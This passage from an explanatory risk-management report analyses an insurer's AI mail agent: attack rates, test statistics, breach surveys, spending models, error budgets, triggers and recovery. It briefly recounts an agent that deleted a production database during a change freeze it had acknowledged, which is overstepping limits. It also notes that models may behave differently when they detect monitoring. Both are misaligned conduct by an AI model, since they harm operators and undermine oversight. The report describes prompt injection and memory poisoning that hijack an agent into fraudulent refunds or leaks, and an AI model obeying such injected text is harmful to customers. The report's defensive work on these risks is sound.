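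The insurer can use the same calculation to decide what to investigate first. If it could establish that exactly 1 email in 10,000 carries an attack, and learned nothing else, the average would fall to about $97,000, just within the budget. Staff could estimate the rate by reading a random sample of mail, but if the rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 emails would contain one attack on average and often none. A scanner can check all the mail cheaply, but it counts only the attacks it detects.

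### What testing can establish

The insurer can attack its own agent to estimate the share of attacks that succeed. Even if every attempt fails, the true rate could be above zero. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same limit.

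| Attempts, none successful | Rate that the result supports, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below 9.5% |
| 150 | below 2% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |

The Decoder reported zero successes in 129 scenarios for browser agents running Opus 5. By this rule, that result supports a success rate below 2.3%, which isn't enough by itself to justify the insurer's assumption of 2%.

A single success in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6%. If a team blocks the email that worked and reruns the same 300 attempts with no successes, the rerun shows that the team has fixed that one email. The 1% limit still doesn't apply, because the attacks are no longer new to the defence.

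The limits also assume that the test attacks are independent and resemble those the agent will face. Three hundred rewordings of one hidden instruction provide much less evidence than 300 different ideas. No number of fixed tests covers an attacker who adapts, and *The Attacker Moves Second* used adaptive attacks to get past twelve defences. The insurer can include adaptive attackers in its calculation as a separate group. Suppose one of the year's 20 attacks comes from someone who has practised until the email works. The expected number of hijacks rises from 0.4 to 1.38, of which that attacker accounts for 1, and the expected loss rises to about $200,000.

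If the insurer tests the whole chain, it would need about 1,500 attempts without any harm to support the claim that fewer than 0.2% of attacks cause harm. Testing each layer separately takes less work. If 20 of 1,000 attempts hijack the agent, the hijack rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. For the platform, testers can skip the model and send forbidden requests straight to the payment system, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. Because the payment rules are ordinary code, testers need to try every kind of request but don't have to repeat each one thousands of times.

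### What loss surveys measure

Tests can't show what a breach would cost or how many people will attack. Published surveys include numbers for both, but the insurer has to check who answered and what they counted.

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, and at $6.3 million in financial services. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data from 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Because the study included only organisations that had been breached, the averages can help estimate the size of losses but not how often they happen.

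Help Net Security's *Data breach cost 2026 averaged $4.99 million, AI attacks ran higher* (2026) reports that about one in five of the organisations in the study, all of which had a data breach, had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from one in eight a year earlier. Because the study covers only breached organisations, this doesn't mean that a company with an AI system has a 20% chance of an incident. If 5% of all companies had a breach in a year and a fifth of those breaches involved AI, a company's chance of an AI-related breach that year would be 1%.

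If the insurer used $6.3 million as the mean loss for all its harmful events, its expected loss would be $252,000. That is probably too high, because Ponemon excluded very small breaches. The smallest breach it included exposed 2,590 records. Its average therefore leaves out incidents such as an agent exposing a few customers' files or paying a batch of false refunds. Ponemon also excluded very large breaches, and the largest it included exposed 115,380 records, so the average is a poor guide to the loss from the theft of a whole customer database.

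The insurer can instead work out how severe its losses would have to be to change the decision. With 0.04 harmful events a year, the budget allows a mean loss of $2.5 million per event. If small events cost $0.5 million and severe ones $10 million, the agent exceeds the budget when more than 21% of harmful events are severe. That is about twice the 10% the insurer assumed.

The costs also arrive over several years. In an older edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, organisations under strict data-protection rules incurred 53% of their costs in the first year after a breach, 32% in the second and 16% later. A budget that counts only the first 12 months of costs would miss nearly half the total, so the insurer should charge the full cost of an event to the year in which it happens. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) attributes 63% of the cost to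 lost business and to detecting and escalating the breach, so most of the cost isn't stolen money.

Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour, so IBM has an interest in the results. In that older edition, IBM called its sample of 507 companies non-scientific. According to Help Net Security, the study found that 92% of organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. But only two in five of all organisations apply such controls to their models and data, so many of those without an AI incident must have lacked them too. The higher rate among organisations with an incident suggests that access controls help, though it doesn't establish how much.

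The most quotable figure on incident frequency comes from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, in which 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the previous year. The Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. People who choose to answer a survey about agent security may well have had more trouble with agents than people who ignore it.

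The announcement of the results doesn't define an incident. It states that every respondent with an incident reported some material effect on the business, which is surprising, because security teams deal with many minor incidents that have none. Either the respondents counted only serious cases or the questions encouraged them to name an effect. The Paypers specifies that the figures for these effects are shares of the organisations that had an incident, so the 35% that reported financial losses are about 23% of the whole sample.

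Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), found a lower rate, with 47% of respondents having experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, another seller of agent security, sponsored that survey, which collected 445 responses in September and November 2025. The 18-point difference is too large to be chance if both samples were random. Incidents may have become more common between the surveys, but the questions and the respondents also differed.

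Even if 65% were exactly right, the insurer couldn't put it into the formula, because it is a rate per organisation and organisations run different numbers of agents. If incidents occur independently, 65% corresponds to about one incident a year per organisation. That is about 0.1 a year per agent in a company with ten agents and 0.01 in a company with a hundred. The insurer's estimate of 0.04 harmful events a year lies between the two, so the survey neither supports nor contradicts it. The insurer's own records of suspicious emails and refused refunds will be more useful than either survey once there are enough of them.

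### How much to spend on reducing the loss

An estimate of expected loss also helps the insurer decide how much to spend on security. In the standard model, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, each extra dollar spent on security lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before. The insurer should keep spending until another dollar would save less than a dollar of expected loss.

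Suppose the insurer faces the higher attack rate, with an expected loss of $580,000, and every $50,000 it spends halves the remaining loss. The first $50,000 saves $290,000, the second saves $145,000 and the third saves $72,500. A fourth would save only $36,250, so the insurer should stop at $150,000, which is 26% of the original loss. This would leave an expected loss of $72,500, which is within its budget. At the lower attack rate, with an expected loss of $58,000, even the first $50,000 would save only $29,000 and wouldn't be worth spending.

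Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of curves they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the original expected loss. The limit is easy to derive when each additional unit of spending removes a constant share of the remaining risk. If the original expected loss is *X* and spending *z* reduces it to *X* × *e*^(−*kz*), the best amount to spend is ln(*kX*)/*k*. Dividing by *X* gives the share ln(*kX*)/(*kX*), which reaches its maximum of 1/*e* when *kX* equals *e*.

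The 37% is a ceiling, so a company that always spends 37% will usually spend too much. The model assumes that the company cares only about its average loss and counts only losses that it bears itself. A company worried about one ruinous event, or about how a leak would harm its customers, has reason to spend more.

The ceiling holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Some controls don't meet this condition, and Kjell Hausken and Jan Willemson each published counterexamples in 2006. Suppose the insurer hires staff to read emails before the agent does. Each $100,000 pays for checking another fifth of the mail, and the staff catch every attack in the mail they check. Each $100,000 then removes $116,000 of the $580,000 loss, so it is worth spending $500,000, or 86% of the loss, to check everything. This breaks the condition because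 $116,000 is a larger share of the remaining loss each time.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, extends the model to companies deploying AI. Gordon and Loeb treat the risk as given, whereas in Choi's model it depends on how widely the company uses AI and how much authority it gives the systems. The company chooses its level of deployment, α, and its security spending, *d*, to maximise

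(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + *d*)] × λαθ − *d*.

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the company's working practices suit it, and λ is how severe a breach would be given the company's containment. The first terms are the productivity gain minus the growing cost of reorganising work. The fraction α/(α + *d*) is the probability of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with spending, and λαθ is the damage a breach does. Damage increases with θ because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems broader access before they have the controls to contain them.

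When λθ is greater than 1, the best choices are *d* = α(√(λθ) − 1) and α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), as long as this α is positive. The next table uses these formulas with μ = 6 and arbitrary units.

| Capability θ | Best deployment with no breach risk | Best deployment, severe breaches (λ = 4) | Security spending, severe breaches | Best deployment, well-contained breaches (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
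| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 9 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 10 |

When breaches are severe, raising capability from 1 to 4 makes the company deploy less AI and more than double its security spending. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. In this example, it ends above 4, where capability is high enough for productivity to outweigh the extra danger. If the company contains breaches better, deployment rises with capability throughout. The solution also keeps security spending to at most a quarter of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing on security, well under Gordon and Loeb's ceiling.

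Choi makes the link between capability and authority a condition of the model, and doesn't claim that it holds for all AI systems. The surveys Choi cites, including one in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed, are consistent with the link but don't test it. No one could use the model to calculate the insurer's spending in dollars. Its practical lesson is that the insurer can break the link by installing a more capable AI model without giving the agent any new permissions. The extra capability then brings little extra damage.

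### Component budgets and ordinal scores

The earlier division of the budget gives $70,000 to improper refunds and $30,000 to exposed records. If the $0.5 million events are refund frauds and the $10 million events are leaks of customer records, refunds account for $18,000 of the expected loss and records for $40,000. The agent's total expected loss is within budget, but the loss from records is $10,000 over its share, even before the insurer adds the risk of stolen tokens.

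Banerjee and Raju designed CENTRY to detect this while a system is running. Nobody can observe a component's risk directly, so CENTRY would monitor the AI system's inputs and actions, compare them with its predictions, and use the difference to update its estimate of each component's risk. The goal is to keep every component within its limit over a set period with a chosen probability, such as 95%. CENTRY doesn't need access to the model's internals, which suits a company that buys a hosted service.

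The division into components is less solid than the budget's arithmetic suggests. Banerjee and Raju describe it as a working allocation and don't claim that the components cause harm independently. If a poisoned refund rule does damage only because the agent can also issue large refunds, someone has to decide which component to assign the risk to. The promised probability also depends on well-calibrated estimates and an available intervention that works. An organisation can train the monitor on records that link past behaviour to known causes, but the insurer has few of these for its agent.

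In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) propose a scoring system that needs much less information. They sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 kinds of vulnerability and gave each kind a likelihood from 0 to 5 and an impact from 1 to 5. The likelihood is based on how often a vulnerability appears in the incident database compared with the others. A formula converts the product of likelihood and impact into a severity between 0 and 1. The final score combines this severity, weighted at 35%, with ratings for the setting, regulation, technical exposure, public reach and remaining weaknesses.

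For a general-purpose public chatbot, prompt injection scores 0.756, the same as training-data poisoning and leaks of personal information. These scores are ordinal, so they can rank risks, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. Abuse of feedback loops has a likelihood of 0 but still scores 0.438, because the five ratings count even when the severity is zero. In the loss formula, by contrast, an event with a likelihood of 0 adds nothing to the expected loss.

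The scores would also not reflect the changes that matter most to the insurer. A tenfold increase in attacks on its agent would leave the likelihood at 5, because it is based on incidents reported worldwide. Improving the rating for remaining weaknesses from 0.60 to 0.40, the best value in the suggested range, would lower the score only from 0.756 to 0.726. By contrast, a platform control that stops 90% of hijacks reduces the expected loss from injection by 90%.

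Muhammad and colleagues' severity formula makes the worst combinations of likelihood and impact stand out less, although they say it makes them stand out more. Raising the product of likelihood and impact from 0 to 8 adds 0.617 to the severity, while raising it from 12 to 20 adds only 0.146. They also run 10,000 simulations for each vulnerability, varying likelihood and impact by up to 10% either way. The simulations show how far the score moves under those assumptions, but not the chance of losing any particular amount of money.

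CORTEX is still useful to a company that starts with no figures. Its 29 categories work as a checklist, and the insurer might use them to notice that its estimate has no line for poisoned data. The insurer could then use the scores to decide which missing lines to estimate first, but it can't compare a score of 0.756 with a budget of $100,000.

### Whether the numbers are too precise

The $58,000 estimate is less precise than it looks because the insurer guessed several of its inputs. Multiplying uncertain numbers compounds the uncertainty, and the top of the simulation's 90% range was almost 300 times the bottom. Even that range depended on guesses about the inputs. A board that sees "$58,000" may overlook this uncertainty and assume the agent has $42,000 to spare. The formula is also easy to abuse. An analyst whose estimate comes to $116,000 can halve it by changing the attack share from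 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, and nobody at the insurer has the data to dispute the change.

The usual reply is that a verbal rating hides the same guesses. A manager who calls the risk "medium" is also guessing how many attacks will arrive and what they will cost, but colleagues can't check those guesses or add two "mediums" together. With a formula, they can at least see that the result depends mostly on the attack share, and ask where that number came from.

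This reply is strong when the insurer uses the formula to compare controls. Halving the share of attacks that hijack the agent halves the expected loss from injection whether there are 20 attacks a year or 200, so the ranking of two controls can stay the same despite large errors in the other inputs. The insurer can also use the formula to identify a design that is far over budget. With the same ranges around a middle estimate of $580,000, there is an 85% chance that the true expected loss exceeds $100,000. The reply is weak when an estimate falls slightly below the limit, because the insurer cannot distinguish $58,000 from $100,000 with inputs this poor.

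The insurer can make the numbers harder to misuse by rounding them, reporting the range along with the average, and recording each input's source and the value at which it would change the decision. The board can then question a statement such as "The agent passes if fewer than 35 emails a year carry an attack." The people who will benefit from the agent shouldn't be the only ones choosing the inputs.

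The insurer can also act without a better estimate of the attack rate. Suppose it restricts the agent to the record of the customer whose email it is handling, and this reliably prevents the $10 million leak through injection. If every remaining harmful event costs $0.5 million, the middle estimate falls to $20,000 and the average across the same wide ranges falls from $257,000 to about $89,000. This brings the expected loss from injection within the budget by reducing the one input the insurer controls directly.

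## Tracking the budget while the system runs

An estimate made before launch goes out of date as attackers, the model and the mail change. The insurer therefore has to compare its estimate with what happens once the agent is running, and decide in advance what to do if they differ. Software companies have used a method like this for years, although they designed it for accidents rather than attacks.

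### Error budgets in software operations

Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping large online services running, allows some failures because each improvement in reliability costs more than the one before and users eventually stop noticing the difference. Product managers set a service level objective, which is the share of requests that the service should handle correctly. The error budget is the share that may fail. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with a 99.9% objective that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them.

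Developers want to release new features quickly, while the operations team wants to avoid the outages that releases cause. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, a monitoring system measures the failures so that neither side has to trust the other's count. Under Thurgood's policy, if a service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and address the root cause.

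The stop rule works because the company controls the main cause of failure. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so a team that makes fewer changes should have fewer outages. Google adds that the operations team needs the authority to stop a launch.

The insurer can apply this method to its tolerance of 1 improper refund in 1,000. If the agent issues 10,000 refunds in a quarter, the tolerance allows 10 improper ones. Ordinary mistakes, such as paying the same claim twice, happen often enough for the insurer to count them, and many will follow a change to the agent's instructions or model. If the count reaches 11, the insurer can stop making such changes until it finds the cause.

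### Why losses from attacks arrive too late

The method works badly for the insurer's budget of $100,000 a year because losses from attacks are rare and large. The insurer expects 0.04 harmful events a year, or one every 25 years, so in most years the agent would have no recorded losses. The smallest harmful event in the estimate costs $500,000, so a single event would take recorded losses from 0% to at least 500% of the budget, with no chance for the insurer to intervene in between.

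Google Cloud (2018) describes a milder version of this problem. If a major outage uses up a month's budget in one day, releases would freeze for a month, which may not be acceptable. Under the same rule, the insurer's agent would stop for five years after one refund fraud.

Attackers also reuse an email that works, so a low loss rate last month is weak evidence about next month. Freezing releases doesn't stop them and could delay a payment rule that would. The insurer needs a rule that restricts the agent's actions instead of its developers' releases.

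A count of errors also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Google compares a contacts application that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Even if the number of errors is the same, Google considers it appropriate to take down the whole service in the second case.

The insurer can get earlier evidence by counting near misses and control failures. A near miss occurs when a control stops a hijack or other compromise before it causes loss, for example when the payment system refuses a refund above the limit. A control failure occurs when a control fails a test, even if no attacker has noticed. If platform controls stop 90% of hijacks, there will be nine near misses for every harmful event.

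This greatly affects how quickly the insurer can discover a mistake. If attacks are ten times as common as it thinks, it has a 67% chance of a year without a harmful event, but only a 1.8% chance of a year without a hijack.

### A budget formula with severity weights

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, adapts the error budget to AI systems. Each observed failure gets a weight of 3 if it is critical, 2 if high, 1 if medium and 0.5 if low. Each type of use has a maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests: 1 for decisions such as credit approval, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The share of the budget used is

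*U* = [*W* / (*N* / 1,000)] / *B* × 100%,

where *W* is the sum of the weights, *N* is the number of requests and *B* is the maximum. A system is "healthy" below 50%, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, "warning" from 80% to 100% and "breached" above 100%.

The worked example contains an error. A credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, so *W* is 5. That is 0.05 per 1,000 requests, or 5% of the maximum of 1, which is healthy. Bajaj's table gives 50% and a status of "warning", although 50% would only be "elevated". A warning would require 27 critical failures in the month. The table's figure of 0.16% for a customer chatbot is correct.

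Even when calculated correctly, the formula suits the insurer's large losses poorly. Bajaj classes claims assistance as customer-facing, with a maximum of 5, and the insurer's agent handles 50,000 emails a quarter. One critical failure adds 3/50, or 0.06 per 1,000 emails, which is 1.2% of the budget. The agent could therefore have 83 critical failures in a quarter without exceeding the budget. If each were a $500,000 fraud, the insurer would lose more than $41 million. The formula also divides by all requests, so an increase in harmless mail lowers the reported budget use without preventing any harm.

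The maximums need better support too. Bajaj describes the strictest one as consistent with Basel requirements for banks, but cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is a separate set of rules.

The insurer can still apply the status bands to money by dividing its current estimate of expected loss by $100,000 and recalculating whenever it gets new evidence. Its estimate before launch, including stolen tokens, was $88,000, so the agent would start at 88%, in the warning band.

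### Revising the estimate after near misses

The insurer expects 0.4 hijacks a year, or 0.1 a quarter. Suppose three separate attacks hijack the agent in one quarter, and the payment system refuses every refund they request. If hijacks occur independently and the expected number is λ, the chance of three or more is

1 − *e*^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2).

With λ at 0.1, this is about 0.015%, or one quarter in 6,500. A wrong estimate is a much more likely explanation than the insurer's bad luck.

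Other rates predict the three hijacks much better.

| Hijacks a year | Expected in a quarter | Chance of exactly three in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.015% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 12 | 3 | 22.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 0.8% |

A rate of twelve hijacks a year best fits the three seen this quarter, but one quarter is limited evidence, and the insurer had some reason to expect fewer. Bayes' rule combines the new evidence with that earlier expectation. It multiplies how plausible each rate seemed beforehand by the chance of three hijacks in a quarter at that rate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the insurer starts from the wide ranges in its simulation, its new average estimate is about 8 hijacks a year.

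With the same assumptions about harm and cost, the expected loss from injection rises to more than $1.1 million a year, and the chance of a $10 million loss rises above 7%. The agent is far over both limits, although the insurer hasn't yet lost any money.

The three refusals show that the controls are working, but they give little reason to think the controls are better than expected. The insurer had already assumed that controls would stop 90% of hijacks, and at that rate the chance of stopping all three is 0.9³, or 73%.

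Staff have to check that the attacks are separate. If all three hijacks came from copies of one email, the insurer should count them as one successful attack. The chance of at least one in a quarter was 9.5% under the original estimate, so this alone would not justify a large revision. The insurer would still need to block the email quickly, because the next copy might ask for a refund below the limit.

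A quarter with no hijacks should lower the estimate only slightly. If hijacks occur at the expected rate, the chance of such a quarter is 90%, but it is still 37% if they are ten times as common.

### Events that reopen an acceptance

The head of claims accepted the risk of one version of the agent under one set of assumptions. A playbook by the company Rise8, which restates US federal policy, describes ongoing authorisation as a decision prompted by either a scheduled date or an event. The insurer's acceptance expires after six months, but these events should reopen the decision sooner.

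| Event | Assumption that may no longer hold | What the insurer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives the agent a new tool or permission | The cost of a harmful event | What an attacker could do with direct access to it |
| The provider updates the model | The share of attacks that hijack the agent | Injection tests on the insurer's own mail |
| Someone publishes an attack on similar agents | The share of attacks that succeed, and how many people can make them | Whether the attack, or a variation of it, works here |
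| A control fails a test | The share of hijacks that cause harm | How long it was broken and what the agent did in that time |
| Attempts rise | The share of emails carrying an attack | Whether the attempts are separate, and the new expected loss |

The insurer may not hear about a model update. Bajaj recounts that in March 2023 developers reported on forums that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although its provider had announced no update. These reports revealed the change about a week after it began. The insurer can look for such changes by running the same test emails every morning and comparing the results.

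The insurer should also decide beforehand what counts as a rise in attempts. At 20 attacks a year, it expects 5 a quarter, and the chance of 12 or more in a quarter is only about 0.5%, so a trigger at 12 would cause few false alarms. But if the true rate rose to 35 a year, where injection alone uses up the budget, that trigger would go off in only about one in six quarters. The insurer therefore needs a second trigger, based on the 12-month total, to catch a gradual increase.

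### What to do at each level of use

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) extends the error budget to agents' decisions. Policy breaches and actions outside an agent's permitted scope count against the budget, along with ordinary errors. The agent gets more freedom while plenty of its budget remains, and people review more of its decisions as the budget runs down. The paper's empirical work covers recorded failures, available tools and public deployments, so it doesn't test whether this rule reduces losses. The insurer could adapt the rule as follows.

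| Estimated share of budget used | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Continue with the present permissions | Head of claims |
| 50% to 80% | Narrow the agent's permissions | Head of claims |
| 80% to 100% | Also require staff to approve refunds | Head of claims, who informs the chief risk officer |
| Above 100% | Suspend refunds and decide again whether to accept the risk | Chief risk officer, or the board if the limit on large losses is at stake |

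At 88%, the insurer would start by having staff approve refunds. If it then limited the agent to the record of the customer whose email the agent is handling, the total expected loss, including from stolen tokens, would fall to $50,000, and the insurer could restore some of the agent's freedom.

After the three hijacks, the same restriction would leave an expected injection loss of about $400,000. Staff would have to stop more than 80% of the remaining improper refunds to bring the total within the budget. The insurer has no evidence that they would catch that many, so it should suspend refunds while it investigates. The agent can still sort mail and look up policies.

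Approval only helps if the agent then takes the action that staff approved. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), each approval expires and covers only one tool call with its exact details. A hijacked agent therefore can't use an approval for a $40 refund to pay $4,000 to someone else. Staff time is also limited, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget alongside money and risk.

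The insurer has to enforce a suspension in code. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction not to touch production, but nothing in the software enforced it. The paper suggests asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code. During a suspension, the insurer could use a daily test refund for this, like the one for catching misconfigured controls. Telukunta and colleagues also recommend quarterly drills in which staff use the emergency switches and record how long they take.

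A quarterly review is too slow to stop a malicious email that starts working on a Friday night, so the insurer also needs a circuit breaker, a rule in code that suspends a function automatically, for example after three refused refunds in an hour. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) makes a similar case for budgets on each task, because they set a point at which an agent must stop, hand over to a person or undo its work.

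Attackers could exploit these rules by sending hundreds of crude injections to get refunds suspended for everyone. A rise in attempts should therefore prompt a new estimate, but only a hijack or a failed control should trigger automatic suspension. A breach calls for an immediate shutdown, however much of the budget remains.

The people who depend on the agent also have a reason to classify a hijack as a harmless error. Thurgood's policy sends disagreements over the count to the chief technology officer. The insurer could have its security team classify each event and let the chief risk officer settle disputes.

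An error budget recovers as old failures drop out of the four-week window. The insurer's budget should recover only when a new control or better evidence lowers the estimate, since an attacker can wait four weeks.

### What undetected failures do to the figures

All these calculations count only the failures that somebody noticed. Bajaj uses the term "evaluation blindness" for when a measurement looks normal while the system is failing and no other signal reveals the problem. One example is Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. No part of the system checked its answers against the airline's policy, and a tribunal later held the airline liable.

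Bajaj classified 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents, or 53%, as silent, meaning no alarm went off and people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The incidents came from sources such as court records, regulators and the press, so they aren't a random sample. The true share of silent failures could be higher, because the sample can't include failures that nobody discovered.

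The insurer's count of near misses has a similar gap. An attacker who keeps each request just below the refund limit gets paid without being counted as a near miss. If the count falls from five a quarter to none, attackers may have given up or learned the limit.

The insurer can estimate how many hijacks it misses by planting test attacks in its own mail. Suppose its monitoring detects 60 of 100 planted hijacks. If it then detects three real hijacks, it can estimate that about five occurred, and a budget that appears 60% used when counting only detected hijacks would be fully used. Even this correction may be too small, because planted attacks tend to resemble those the insurer already knows about.

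Random audits of paid refunds can find fraud that no control stopped. But to show with 95% confidence that the system is within its tolerance of 1 in 1,000, staff would have to check about 3,000 refunds, or about 33 a day for a quarter, and find nothing wrong.

The insurer can't take a complete monitoring plan from a standard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, drew on three 2025 workshops and a review of 87 papers. It found a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Practitioners were unsure what to measure, how often, and how large a change should prompt action. It was also unclear what should trigger a new evaluation. The insurer therefore has to justify its own triggers and percentages.

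Companies also share too little about incidents for others to learn from them, partly because they have little incentive to. Deception is also hard to spot, since a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. This is another reason for the insurer to base its counts on tool calls and payment records.

Rao and colleagues collected problems that practitioners and researchers described, but didn't measure how common each one is. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so some of the tools that were missing then may now exist. One problem, logs scattered across separate systems, clearly applies to the insurer. The mail system holds the original email, the harness records the tool calls and the payment system records the refusals. Unless all three use the same case number, staff may not be able to connect a refused refund to the hidden instruction that caused it, and would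 then count a hijack as an ordinary error.

The insurer should report its detection rate alongside its budget use. Otherwise, a team could improve its reported figure by monitoring less.

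## What a recovery plan has to restore

Once the insurer has stopped a compromised agent, it has to start answering mail again without bringing back whatever the attacker changed. The latest backup, which staff would usually restore after a disk failure, may contain the poisoned document or false memory that caused the trouble, so they need to know how to find a clean copy of each part of the system.

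### Four limits on disruption

The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest an organisation plans to take to get a service working again. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest amount of recent data, measured in time, that it is prepared to lose. If the insurer copies its document index once a night, a failure just before the next copy loses almost a day of changes, so the insurer can't promise an RPO shorter than 24 hours.

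Maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) is the longest interruption to a business process that the organisation could bear. It applies to the work, such as answering complaints, whereas the recovery time objective (RTO) applies to a system that supports the work. *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) sets the RTO shorter than the MTD, because staff still have to re-enter data and clear a backlog after the system returns.

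UK financial regulators use a fourth term, impact tolerance, for the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service. A service is important if its failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the firm or the financial system. The tolerance must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required banks, larger insurers and other covered firms to be able to stay within their tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions.

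An impact tolerance is based on harm to other people, whereas an MTD can reflect whatever the organisation cares about, including its own revenue. A customer waiting for an insurance payment to repair a roof may suffer badly within days, even though the delay costs the insurer almost nothing. Impact tolerance also differs from risk tolerance because it assumes the disruption has happened, regardless of how likely it was.

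The insurer might choose these values:

| Limit | Applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| RTO | The mail agent | 2 days |
| RPO | The document index | 24 hours |
| MTD | Answering complaints, including clearing the backlog | 5 days |
| Impact tolerance | Paying customers what they are owed | No payment more than 5 days late, and no more than 500 customers waiting at once |

An insurer could meet the 2-day recovery time objective (RTO) by restoring a poisoned index within an hour. The insurer should therefore count the service as working only after staff have checked that the restored copy is clean.

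### What the continuity standards require

NIST SP 800-34, a guide by Swanson and colleagues, sets out seven steps for US federal agencies. An agency writes a contingency policy, analyses the business impact of losing each system, adds preventive controls, chooses recovery strategies, writes the plan, tests it and trains staff, and keeps it up to date. The impact analysis produces the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), recovery time objective (RTO) and recovery point objective (RPO). NIST tied this analysis to the impact levels agencies already assign to their systems, so agencies don't have to judge each system's importance twice.

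NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (SP 800-184) is specifically about recovering from attacks. It covers planning, playbooks, testing and learning from past events, and includes a worked scenario and suggested measurements. NIST wants organisations to have a specific playbook for each possible incident, and gives examples for data breaches and ransomware. Nobody can list every possible incident, but the insurer could start with a poisoned index, a stolen token and an agent that deletes something important, because each needs a different recovery.

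ISO 22301 sets requirements for business continuity management, and an outside body can certify that a company meets them. The company must work out how long each activity can stop before the effects become unacceptable, and set a shorter time for resuming it at a minimum capacity. It must also identify the people, systems and suppliers that each activity depends on, write continuity plans and run exercises. ISO/IEC 27031, revised in 2025, gives guidance on preparing information technology to meet these recovery times.

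None of the four documents specifies how many hours or days a company may take to recover. Minimum capacity is a useful idea for the insurer because an agent can return to service with fewer permissions.

### Restoring the system part by part

A compromise can survive in any part that the attacker changed, and in anything the agent later produced from it.

| Part | How a compromise persists | Clean copy | Evidence that it is clean |
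|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and fine-tuning | Training on poisoned examples, or a swapped file | An earlier version from a trusted source, with screened fine-tuning data | A valid signature, a record of the training data and behavioural tests |
| Instructions | An added or altered sentence | The last version that the owner approved | A line-by-line comparison and the approval record |
| Document index | Poisoned text, and search data computed from it | A snapshot from before the first bad entry, or a new index built from screened originals | The log of additions, a matching fingerprint and a search for related entries |
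| Agent memory | False notes, and later notes based on them | An empty memory, or notes from before the attack | A known source for every note |
| Tool connections | A malicious update, a changed description or an extra connection | Approved versions and settings, freshly installed | File fingerprints and a comparison with the approved list |
| Credentials | Copied keys, or new keys that the attacker created | New credentials | The old keys fail, and every working key is on the insurer's list |
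| Logs | Deleted or altered entries | A separate copy that the agent can't edit | No gaps, and agreement with the mail and payment records |
| Actions elsewhere | Payments, messages and changes in other systems | None | A comparison with the bank's, mail server's and other systems' records |

Instructions are the easiest part to restore because they are short enough for a person to read. Staff also need to check the tool descriptions given to the model, because an attacker can hide an instruction there.

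A document index usually stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let the software search by meaning. If staff delete a document but leave its embeddings and stored text in the index, the agent can still retrieve them. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends removing poisoned data and rebuilding the embeddings. A snapshot of the index also needs the embedding model that produced it, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. So the insurer should record which versions of the model, instructions, index and tools it ran together, and restore them as a set.

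Memory is harder to clean because an agent can restate a falsehood in its own words. Suppose an email leads the insurer's agent to record, falsely, that a builder is an approved repairer, and the agent repeats this in notes on 30 other cases. Deleting the first note leaves the other 30. CoSAI advises deleting or relabelling malicious memories, and resetting the agent's state if they affected its planning. An empty memory is the safest starting point, although staff then have to supply the background on open cases.

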